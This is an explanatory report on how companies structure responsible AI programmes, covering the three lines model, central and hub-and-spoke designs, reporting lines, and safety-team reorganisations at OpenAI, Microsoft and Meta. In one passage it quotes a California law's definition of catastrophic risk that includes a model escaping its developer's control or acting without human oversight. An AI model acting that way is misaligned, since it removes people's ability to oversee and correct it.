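# How companies organise responsible AI programmes and make room for debate on AI safety without stifling innovation

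## What a responsible AI programme is and what it has to achieve

A responsible AI programme consists of the people, rules and procedures a company uses to find, judge and reduce harm from the AI it builds or uses. In a small firm, it may be one lawyer, a policy and a checklist. A large firm may add specialists who test models for bias or dangerous abilities, committees that decide hard cases, and a formal release review that a product or model must pass before the company makes it available. The staff whose main job is to run the programme form the responsible AI function, whatever their department is called.

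### Everyday harm and catastrophic harm

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a method for comparing countries, uses "responsible" to cover human rights, protection from harm, inclusion and the public good. Companies tend to work from a shorter list: whether a model treats groups of people fairly, whether it exposes private data, whether it works reliably, and whether someone could misuse it. Practitioners do not weigh these concerns equally. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found four surveys that compared such concerns. Privacy ranked first in all four, probably because privacy law is already in force.

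AI safety, in the narrower sense, concerns severe or catastrophic harm. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one of the most capable models will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

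A company can address everyday harms without publishing anything on catastrophic ones. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, tracks corporate safety policies. In late 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed IBM as having summarised its AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks. But companies do not always separate the two kinds of harm. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Cohere's safety framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside biological weapons.

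This distinction affects how a company organises the work. A biased lending model harms applicants one at a time, so the lender can measure the harm after release and correct the model, although that comes too late for the people it has already turned down. Waiting for harm before correcting a model is not sensible when the risk is an engineered pathogen. The case for stopping a release in advance is therefore much stronger for catastrophic harm, but the evidence behind any single warning is usually weaker because the event has not happened yet.

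### Three kinds of company

Many companies only use AI. A hospital that buys a triage tool can choose the supplier, set rules for its staff and monitor the results, but it has little influence over how the supplier trained the model. Other companies build products on AI, often by adapting a model that someone else trained. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models themselves. SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 computing operations, counting both original training and later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Some firms, such as Microsoft and Amazon, belong to more than one group because they sell AI products and have also published safety policies for frontier models.

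The developer of an AI model may never see how customers use it, and the company that builds a product on that model may know little about the choices made in developing it. Deng and colleagues call the limit of what anyone in a given company can see the "accountability horizon", a term from an earlier interview study. A warning may have to pass from one company to another before it reaches anyone able to fix the fault.

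### From principles to safety frameworks

Most technology companies began to engage actively with responsible AI in 2018, according to Deng and colleagues. Much of the early effort went into principles. *Responsible AI* (2026) counts more than 160 sets proposed by governments, industry bodies and academics, which largely agree on doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, acting justly and being able to explain what a system does. These principles give little help to an engineer choosing a data set. Even inside companies, principles often lacked force. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes group-wide charters that serve mainly as reference points and that no one can enforce.

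Companies then created permanent offices and procedures. They hired specialists, wrote internal policies, set up cross-departmental committees and built responsible AI criteria into purchasing and product development. The change was gradual and appears most clearly in the research from 2023 onwards.

The first frontier safety framework, an idea METR had introduced, was also published that year. Such a framework is a frontier developer's public policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve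 that had done so. Companies can also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision allows a company to apply what it learns from its own tests, but also to change a limit that has become inconvenient.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, made this voluntary practice mandatory for large frontier developers. They must write, follow and publish a framework, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, notes that New York and Illinois have since taken up similar approaches. Companies still design their own risk management, and officials check what they disclose. In November 2026 California's governor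 proposed to go further. Under the recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If these recommendations, which are not yet law, are enacted, companies will lose some of their freedom to decide what counts as safe enough, but they will still have to organise the people who find out whether a model meets the standard.

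### Two problems every design must solve

A responsible AI programme must get warnings to the people who make decisions. The first person to notice a problem is often far removed from them. It may be a contractor labelling training data, a support agent reading complaints or a junior researcher looking at a strange test result. Deng and colleagues report that data labellers have few ways to object when their instructions seem to build in bias. Where a channel exists, each manager along it can soften the message or withhold it. The remedy is escalation, which means taking a disagreement to someone with more authority than those who could not settle it. People will use it only if they expect an answer and do not expect retaliation, whether by dismissal, demotion or something subtler.

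The people who decide must also be able to act on a warning without delaying the release too long. This depends partly on decision rights, the rules on who may approve, delay, stop or only advise on a release, and partly on when the warning arrives. Suppose a tester finds a serious flaw the day before a launch that the company has already advertised. The executive in charge can release the product with the flaw or accept the cost of delay, the value lost for each week the release waits. Had the tester found the flaw two months earlier, an engineer might have fixed it in a few days. In practice, product teams often set the schedule and leave specialists too little time for a serious evaluation.

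Catching faults and releasing products quickly can conflict. Adding reviewers and reporting channels makes it more likely that someone will catch a fault, but it lengthens the review queue, and an executive who receives forty minor warnings a week may skim a serious one. Reducing review lets products ship sooner but makes it less likely that someone will raise a difficult concern.

### The three lines

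Banks and many other companies already divide this labour in a standard way, called the three lines model. Product teams own the risk, a second group advises and challenges them, and internal audit checks both. The model probably took shape around 2000, and it spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which bad risk management helped cause. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI companies could apply it.

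At a software company that wants to sell a tool for ranking job applicants, for example, the product manager and engineers are the first line. They test whether the tool marks down older applicants without good reason, fix what they find, and are accountable for the result. Legal and risk staff, the second line, explain discrimination law, help design the test, and object if the sample contains only a handful of people over fifty. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the tests took place, whether the legal and risk staff had the skill and access to challenge the work, and whether the company acted on what they found. The auditors report to the board, so the directors do not have to rely only on managers who want the sale. Schuett proposes that responsibility for the risk run from the product manager up to a single senior executive, because sharing it among several tends to dilute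 it.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which maintains the model, treats the lines as roles rather than departments. All three operate at once, and one team can both build a product and advise on its risks. However, the advisers are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. Internal audit is more independent because the board hires and fires its head and can meet that person without executives present. A responsible AI function that advises product teams therefore remains part of management, even when its leader has direct access to the board.

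When Schuett wrote, the big technology companies had internal auditors who tended to neglect AI's effects on society, and the research labs usually had no internal audit. European rules have since pushed developers towards something similar to internal audit. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers assign responsibility for the most serious risks to the board, senior executives and operational teams, and to any internal and external assurance providers they have, according to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

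In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. The nearest evidence covers only internal audit. Thirty-seven audit chiefs at multinationals in Germany took part in a survey that compared audited with unaudited business units, and managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceived risk rather than actual harm.

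Critics of the model point out that product teams are rewarded more for revenue than for caution. Advisers may gradually adopt the outlook of the people they advise, lack the expertise to contradict them, or see only what the product team chooses to show. Each of the three groups can also assume that another has caught a problem. Schuett takes these as reasons to implement the model carefully rather than abandon it, which seems fair, since a company without it still has to assign all three jobs. But the model is mostly useful for getting information to the board. It adds layers of work, internal auditors in other industries have a reputation for arriving too late, and assigning the three roles does not by itself settle who may stop a release.

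### What studies of companies have found

The fullest picture of how this works in practice comes from Deng and colleagues, who reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners published between 2018 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and then followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They read every paper themselves, without generative AI, and grouped the findings into themes. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies that met the review's criteria, so they know the field from inside and have some stake in it.

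The studies found a change in who does responsible AI work. In the earlier studies, it fell to individual advocates. Developers found bias by chance or began a fairness check after an informal conversation at work, and many had never tested for fairness. From 2023, the studies describe dedicated engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, with regular testing and documentation. Some staff were assessed partly on how well they documented their work. Much of the evidence for this trend is weakened by comparing different groups of people at different dates, but one study interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They also perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

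Responsible AI work has its own job titles, but in more than 120 of the 161 papers it gets lower priority than other AI development. Teams lack staff, companies assign engineers to the core model first, and leaders push back when a safeguard would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners burn out, and others fear that their reviews are turning into box-ticking. These problems are worse at startups, because they are struggling to stay in business and seldom have a dedicated team.

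That count should be read with caution because it covers papers rather than companies, and many of the interviewees do responsible AI work themselves. Staff in most support departments would probably also say they lack time and money. Still, the complaint recurs across years, roles and industries, and interviewees identify specific points where the work is constrained. This is good evidence that a company can have a formal programme whose staff have little influence over what it releases.

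The evidence on what to do about it is much weaker. Interviews appear in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 participants, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only two papers report controlled experiments. Interviews are useful for learning where people get stuck, but they are a poor way to find out whether moving the safety team, adding a veto or shortening a review would reduce harm. If companies with an independent safety committee have fewer incidents, the committee may be the cause, or cautious founders may have both set up the committee and hired cautious engineers. Without a comparison that separates those explanations, advice on how to design a programme is informed conjecture, even when many practitioners agree with it.

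The evidence gap is widest for frontier developers. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI, and Deng and colleagues say frontier labs in particular still need study. Much of the best evidence on speaking up comes from aviation, nuclear power and general management, which have longer records of how people raise warnings and how organisations respond. Applying that evidence to an AI lab means assuming that the lab resembles a cockpit or a control room in relevant ways. That assumption is safer for how people behave in front of a boss than for how quickly a product should be released.

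## Where the responsible AI function sits in a company

When companies first took up responsible AI, the work often had no official place in the organisation. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them did the work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team. Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews, and when someone raised a question about fairness, colleagues were often unsure whose job it was to deal with it. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

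How far a concern got within a company depended on the seniority and contacts of the person who raised it. A few companies were starting to change this by adding responsible AI duties to ordinary workflows, setting up internal review boards and escalating problems to management. Interviewees hoped for compulsory reviews before new features launched, and people at a later workshop wanted a veto that no one could overrule. Rakova and colleagues found interviewees partly through personal recommendations, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States, so the proportions may not hold for the whole industry. Still, the interviews help explain why companies later created permanent responsible AI teams.

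### Central, distributed and hub-and-spoke designs

Suppose an insurer's motor, home and health divisions each want a model that sorts claims into those to pay at once and those to investigate.

Under a central design, one team at head office writes the standards and checks all three models against them. The insurer gets one set of standards, its few specialists work together, and its directors can see every AI project in one place. Head office pays the team from its own budget, so no division controls the reviewers' pay. But if each division has ten projects and the team has four people, a queue forms. Head-office staff may also miss things that anyone in the health division knows, such as the fact that claims for long illnesses arrive months late, so they are missing from recent data. Spink and Davis (2025) warn of both problems in *Designing AI Governance Structures*, a guide from the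 University of Technology Sydney. They advise keeping policy and high-risk approvals at the centre and letting divisions decide the rest within agreed limits and timeframes.

In a distributed design, each division interprets and applies the company's principles itself, using staff it pays for. Decisions are quicker, and the people making them know the data and the customers. The usual failure is uneven standards. The health division might test its model for age bias while the motor division never thinks of it, so the motor division treats the same customer less carefully. Divisions also duplicate each other's work, and head office may not know how many models the company is running.

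Australia's financial regulator favours a central approach to governing AI. Spink and Davis describe its 2024 review of 624 AI uses at 23 licensed financial firms, which found that the more mature firms had taken a central approach, while the less mature had generally left AI to existing, decentralised arrangements. This is weaker support for centralising than it looks, because the regulator judged the quality of governance rather than counting harms, and a regulator would take clear central ownership as one sign of maturity.

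The hub-and-spoke model is a compromise between central and divisional control. A central team, the hub, sets the standards and handles the riskiest cases, and people in each division apply the standards to everything else. Head office funds the hub, while the divisions usually pay the local staff, many of whom are "champions", employees who do this work alongside another job.

Most experts seem to want a mixture of central and local management. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* gives the views of a panel of 12. Only half agreed that a company should centralise the management of responsible AI, but 11 described some form of mixture. Since several panellists run such programmes themselves, their agreement is mostly evidence of what practitioners find workable. One panellist, Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership, strongly disagreed with centralising, arguing that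 a uniform system of control is poorly suited to complex projects.

A weakness of hub-and-spoke is that local staff often answer to the product head they are supposed to challenge. If an analyst in the health division finds that the claims model wrongly flags people with rare diseases, she has to tell a manager who has already promised a launch date and who writes her appraisal. The insurer can reduce the pressure by giving the hub a say in her appointment, pay and promotion. It can also write rules that send certain projects to the hub automatically, so that she can get a second opinion without having to confront her manager. Spink and Davis suggest triggers such as the use of sensitive data or the automation of significant decisions.

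The hub also needs a sensible scope. It becomes a bottleneck if it is accountable for every use of AI, down to an employee summarising an email, but if it covers only officially recognised AI projects, it will miss tools such as a spreadsheet add-in that someone in the claims department has started using to reject applications. MIT Sloan Management Review adds that a company must spell out the central team's decision rights, or the team will have responsibility without authority.

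### Who holds the job

Companies have usually assigned responsible AI to an existing department. The most detailed figures come from the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* by IAPP, a professional association for privacy professionals, which surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. Privacy departments and legal and compliance departments each held primary responsibility in 22% of organisations, followed by IT at 17%, data governance at 10%, ethics and compliance at 6% and security at 5%. Very few organisations had a stand-alone department for responsible AI.

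Companies often gave responsible AI to whichever department noticed the problem first. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department spotted the legal implications of machine learning in 2018, brought in the IT department, and still runs AI governance. IBM gave the task to its privacy office, which already had a system for tracking privacy assessments across the company. That office, later renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, now has in effect a hub-and-spoke design, with a central team and compliance specialists in the business units. A separate AI Ethics Board governs policy.

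Privacy is prominent in these figures partly because of who answered. Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI Governance Center, said in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias" and that no consistent model exists yet. An undated survey from Ohio State University's Moritz College of Law also found that companies most often assigned responsible AI to people with privacy expertise, but 40% of respondents did not report that their organisation had assigned it to anyone in particular.

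Business leaders gave a different answer in a survey by Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey, which covered several regions but not China and is used in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Among nearly 500 respondents, technology, information security and compliance departments mainly ran AI governance, according to *AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, which discusses the same survey, reports that specialised AI governance roles grew by 17% in 2025 and that companies were moving ownership to these roles from data and analytics teams. So the IAPP figures, now more than two years old, probably understate how many companies have someone working on AI governance full time.

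IAPP also tried to find out which department does the job best. Overall, 52% of respondents were somewhat or totally confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act. The figure was 74% where ethics and compliance led, 67% where privacy led and 36% where IT led, and IAPP concluded that the first two were better candidates than IT. The figures don't justify that conclusion, because they measure confidence rather than compliance, and a sample full of privacy specialists may favour privacy departments. The ethics and compliance group was also small, probably about 40 people. Their organisations averaged 43,460 employees, against 24,565 across the sample, so they may have been confident because they had more lawyers.

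Budgets also limit the choice of structure. Among organisations where privacy or legal departments led AI governance, about two thirds had a budget for it below $100,000. That would hardly pay for one experienced specialist, let alone a hub and a full-time person in every division.

### Reporting lines

Who the head of the function reports to affects what that person hears about, can change and can safely say. In IAPP's survey, the most senior person working on AI governance reported to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, in 23% of organisations, to the chief executive in 17% and to the chief information officer in 14%. The reporting line usually depends on which department owns the work. Where legal and compliance owned it, 56% reported to the general counsel, and where IT owned it, 43% reported to the chief information officer.

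A general counsel has real authority when a product may break the law, and their bonus does not depend on that product's sales. Lawyers also see complaints, contracts and letters from regulators. But they tend to learn about a product when someone asks for advice, which may be late, and Spink and Davis note that they are often less familiar with AI technology. The bigger problem is that a legal department is badly placed to argue for changing a product that is harmful but legal. For example, a chatbot that encourages lonely users to depend on it may break no rule.

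Risk and compliance departments are more used to this sort of argument. They keep risk registers, and in a bank they have regular access to the board's risk committee. Their job in the three lines model is to challenge the business. Yet only 7% of the people in IAPP's survey reported to a chief compliance officer and 4% to a chief risk officer. These departments also don't work closely with the code, so they depend heavily on what product teams choose to tell them.

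A responsible AI function has the best information when it sits in engineering. A specialist who reports to the head of engineering can hear about a design before anyone has built it and can get a fault fixed without a meeting between departments. But the specialist is less independent, because the same executive answers for the launch date. Spink and Davis see a potential conflict of interest when one team both implements AI and oversees it. IT departments may also lack a clear remit. They led AI governance at 17% of the organisations in IAPP's survey, but at 21% of those that complained of having no clear mandate for AI governance.

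A research department offers technical depth and some distance from sales. Researchers at Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center, for instance, found that common ways of scoring attacks on AI systems can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety, a problem that a product team under time pressure might never have looked for. But researchers seldom control a product's schedule, and they have their own careers to consider. One of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that work on a product problem may be unpublishable because it has too little research merit or involves private data. A research-based team can therefore come to neglect problems that harm customers but are less interesting to study.

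The chief executive can overrule every division, so a direct line to that office gives the function more authority than reporting to any other manager would. But the function gets little of the chief executive's time, and a half-hour meeting each month would cover only a handful of cases. The chief executive is also under more pressure than anyone to show growth. Moving the job up the hierarchy does not seem to achieve much by itself. In IAPP's survey, confidence in complying with the AI Act was 71% where the most senior AI governance employee was a senior vice president, but 52% where that person was in the top executive team. Company size may explain some of the gap, because small firms are more likely to give the job to a top executive.

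Reporting to the board gives the function the most independence from management, especially if directors decide who heads it and what that person earns, as they do for internal audit. But directors meet only periodically, so they cannot run a daily review process. They also may not understand the subject. Among IAPP's respondents, 32% said the board's poor understanding of AI governance was an obstacle to reporting on it, and 23% cited its poor understanding of AI itself.

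No single reporting line gives a responsible AI team early information, authority over products and independence from them. A large company can get closer to all three by splitting the job. Specialists work beside engineers and find problems early. Their central head reports to an executive who is not responsible for product revenue, and has a standing right to brief directors without other executives present. This is more complicated than a single chain of command, and it works only if the embedded specialists know that the central head will support them in a dispute.

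### Microsoft's structure in 2026

Microsoft runs a very large hub-and-spoke programme. Its hub, the Office of Responsible AI, created the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the company's six principles into requirements for every AI project. President Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott lead a Responsible AI Council. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the council consists of corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the other business functions, and oversight meetings take place every quarter.

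Microsoft describes the lower levels in *Responsible AI*, a web page about applying the rules to its internal projects. A corporate vice president and a division lead connect each division to the council. Each organisation within the division has one or more lead champions, with a team of champions under them. The champions answer engineers' questions and review their impact assessments, and central experts join them for sensitive uses and generative AI.

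This structure addresses some of the usual weaknesses of a hub. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Standard, so the rules came partly from people closer to the products. The local reviewers also make the volume of projects manageable. Microsoft's IT organisation alone had more than 80 AI projects under way in spring 2026. Because the council's members run parts of the business, they can order changes in their own divisions rather than only recommend them.

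But the same vice presidents also want their products to ship, and the champions may face a smaller version of that conflict. Padmanabha Reddy Madhu, for example, is both a principal software engineer and the champion for an engineering group. Someone in that position understands the software and can give useful advice early. Whether a champion can refuse to approve a colleague's project depends a good deal on who decides the champion's next promotion.

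Microsoft's documents differ on how its responsible AI office relates to the board. In *Responsible AI*, published in March 2026 and edited in May, the company writes that the office "reports into" the board of directors. In the Transparency Report, which covers the year to June 2026, it writes that responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with the board through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. A reporting line would let directors set the office's work and decide its leader's pay and tenure, whereas regular engagement means only that they receive briefings and can ask questions. The Transparency Report is later, more formal and more specific, so its description is more likely to be accurate. If it is, executives manage the office's work and keep the board informed.

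### A group with more than 50 independent businesses

Microsoft can require its divisions to use one standard and one review tool. This is harder for a holding company whose businesses run their own technology. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, the study that found group-wide charters hard to enforce, examined a multinational with more than 50 business units in sectors such as retail and hospitality. Each unit had its own data systems and the authority to build and release AI. Four of the paper's authors work at Stanford and five at LVMH, the luxury goods group.

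The assessment ran from June 2024 to May 2025. The company's staff chose which AI systems to examine, giving priority to risky or frequently used ones, such as product recommendation and sales forecasting. The team then sent written questions, interviewed people at group and unit level, and read policies and model documentation. For each system, it looked at nine topics, including fairness, privacy, reliability and accountability.

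The researchers found four patterns:

- Units adopted the group's guidance to very different degrees, and its influence depended heavily on internal relationships and local champions.
- Teams had tools for testing fairness and explaining models, but often could not tell which measures mattered for a particular use. Some tested for fairness and others looked only at performance.
- Practice varied by region and by type of work, so marketing and forecasting teams could accept different levels of risk.
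- Responsibility for oversight was scattered across strategy, risk, legal and engineering teams. High-risk projects often had no single escalation path, and a unit might deal with an incident without telling the rest of the group.

The failure to share incidents between units seems the most serious of these problems. Uneven standards can be reasonable when one unit uses AI to recommend handbags and another uses it to screen job applicants. But if a unit keeps its incidents to itself, another can repeat the same mistake, and head office will not know that it is recurring.

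As a remedy, the researchers propose a design with three layers. The base layer is a compulsory minimum for every unit, consisting of a shared charter, standard documentation, a checklist for spotting high-risk uses and named roles. In the second layer, central teams supply tools, training and simple reporting channels. In the third, the units remain responsible for applying the tools, reviewing and monitoring their own systems, and reporting incidents. The aim is "visibility over control", so that the group knows where its businesses use AI and who has checked it, without approving every project.

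This is a sensible response to the findings, but the researchers did not test whether it works. They had no direct access to code or system data, and the study was partly a self-assessment because LVMH staff helped run it. The proposal also leaves a gap in enforcement, because someone at head office must be able to act when a profitable unit ignores the template. The group may have more influence through its software, because it had helped develop more than half of the AI systems its units used. A safeguard built into a shared system applies in every unit that uses it, even where staff have not read the charter.

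### Choosing a design

No one has shown that one of these designs prevents more harm than the others. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, found little evidence that any single governance model consistently does better. A company therefore has to choose based on its own circumstances. The case for central decisions is stronger when its uses of AI are more dangerous, but those decisions are harder to enforce when its divisions are more independent. Size matters mainly because, in a larger company, teams wait longer for decisions and are further removed from the people who make them.

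Small firms seldom have any formal arrangement. BSI reports that 16% of small and medium-sized enterprises have governance programmes, compared with 34% of large ones. A firm of 50 people does not need a committee or a full-time specialist. Spink and Davis suggest one accountable executive, with a small group from different departments or some outside advisers, working from templates. The chief executive could take the role, keep a list of every AI tool and product, and require a one-page assessment before a new use begins. Someone who did not build the system should read the assessment, and an outside expert should check any use that could seriously affect a person's health, job or finances. Staff also need a named director or adviser to approach when they disagree with the chief executive.

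The table applies this reasoning to six kinds of company. It is a judgement from the cases and arguments above.

| Company | Risk from its AI | Autonomy of divisions | Suitable design | Essential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm of 50 people using ordinary AI tools | Low | None | One accountable executive | List of AI uses, one-page assessment, second reader, named contact outside management |
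| Firm of 50 people selling a hiring or medical tool | High | None | One accountable executive with outside experts | All of the above, plus an outside check before release and after major changes |
| Mid-sized company with a few related products | Moderate | Low | Central team | Head who reports outside product management, time limits for reviews, simple route for low-risk projects |
| Large company with several divisions | Mixed | Moderate | Hub-and-spoke | Common standard, local reviewers, automatic referral of high-risk cases, hub's say in local reviewers' promotion |
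| Large bank, insurer or hospital group | High | Low to moderate | Hub-and-spoke with central approval of high-risk uses | Local specialists on the hub's payroll, regular access to a board committee |
| Holding company with independent businesses | Mixed | High | Distributed, with a compulsory minimum | Group-wide list of AI uses, incident reporting, one escalation path, safeguards in shared software, a group executive who can enforce the minimum |

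## Separate safety teams or safety work inside product and research teams

After settling its reporting lines, a company has to decide where its safety specialists work. It can keep them in a separate team with its own head, budget and research plan, or place them in the teams that build models and products, where they share the engineers' meetings and deadlines. OpenAI and Meta have both moved from the first arrangement towards the second, and critics have often seen the change as a retreat from safety.

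### The case for embedding specialists

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to remember what users tell it. At the first design meeting, a safety specialist on the product team suggests that the chatbot store health details only if the user agrees. The change takes an engineer an afternoon. A separate safety team might first see the feature at release review, when the same change could take weeks.

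Embedded staff also know more about how a system behaves, because they see the failed training runs and odd results that nobody writes up. The technology news site TNW notes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that a central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on. Having such a team may also encourage engineers to think of safety as somebody else's job.

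Frequent releases strengthen the argument for putting safety work inside product and research teams. According to Gizmodo, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in July 2026 that the company was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. A team that needs a month to examine each model cannot keep up if the company releases one every few weeks.

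### The case for a separate team

Safety specialists embedded in other teams are easy to divert. When a launch slips, the product lead may ask one of them to spend a month fixing bugs, and then another month. Less safety work then gets done, even though nobody decided to cut it. A separate team has its own budget and task list, so an executive who wants its people for something else has to take them openly.

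Safety specialists can also defend unwelcome findings more easily from outside the product team. A specialist inside the team who reports that a model gives usable help with malware is telling her closest colleagues that months of their work must wait. If she belongs to a separate team, other specialists can check her method before the product lead challenges it, and her manager can argue the case for her.

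Some safety research isn't tied to any product, so a product team with a launch next month would have little reason to fund it. For years OpenAI employed researchers to study how to control artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines roughly as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. Goldman (2024) points out in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the best methods for controlling today's models came from people working on this more distant problem.

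Someone also has to assess how a model's abilities combine. A biologist and a cybersecurity expert on different teams might each judge a model acceptable, but neither might ask what it could do if it broke into a laboratory's computers and interpreted the data there.

Outsiders can also hold a named team to account. Directors or regulators can ask how many people it has, what it found and what the company did in response. Those questions are much harder to answer when fifty people in ten departments spend a fifth of their time on safety work.

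### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work among three teams, as *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) describes. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed models for dangers, and Superalignment studied how to align AI that surpasses human intelligence. These teams replaced a single trust and safety division whose head had stepped down that July.

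OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, to its Superalignment team. The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune (2024) also covered leaks indicating that the team had never received the promised compute.

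OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division rather than keep them isolated. Holmes wrote in The Information that critics had good reason to doubt this structure would give safety enough priority, partly because it seemed to put more power directly under chief executive Sam Altman.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had worked on policies to prepare the company and the wider world for AGI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that OpenAI's new chief economist took over the team's economic research and the remaining staff went to other teams. Brundage said he wanted fewer limits on what he could publish, and thought people often dismissed warnings from industry as hype. OpenAI said it supported his move to independent research and offered him funding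 and early access to models. He hesitated to accept because they might compromise his independence.

In February 2026 OpenAI closed a third team, Mission Alignment, and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Reports differ on what the team did. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it Superalignment's successor, and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* describes the team's focus as "safe" and "trustworthy" AI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. If Platformer is right, the closure took little away from technical safety research, for which OpenAI had a separate team called Alignment.

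The July 2026 merger affected far more people. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Chen said the aim was to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). This aim closely matches the argument for embedding safety work in other teams. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

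In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work on biological, cyber and other risks to senior staff in existing teams. According to the report, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration" between research, safety, security and model development.

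OpenAI denied that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Jain, now described as head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the original claim and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW added the denial to its article but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

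In both accounts, different leaders handle different kinds of risk, but the accounts differ on whether those leaders still form a team. This matters because a shared manager can compare the leaders' findings and notice when one of them is short of staff. If OpenAI's description is accurate, Jain is that manager.

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. According to press reports, the team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Its members worked with product teams to turn the company's AI principles into design choices. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the company over the previous six years.

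Microsoft kept its central responsible AI function but cut a team that helped engineers apply the rules, just as it was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. Even if its total responsible AI staff had grown, those who remained may not have been doing the same work, because a policy specialist cannot easily replace a designer who works alongside engineers and suggests safer versions of features.

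Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and embedded its members in other teams. Most moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure, and the company said that most would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta. It is unclear from the announcement whether the move gave the specialists a say in designs they had previously seen too late or turned them into ordinary product staff within a few months.

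### What would show that safety work had shrunk

Closing a safety team is weak evidence by itself that a company has cut its safety work, because the staff may do the same work under another manager. A team may also lose half its people and keep its name. Four kinds of evidence would be more informative, and OpenAI's history includes a little of each.

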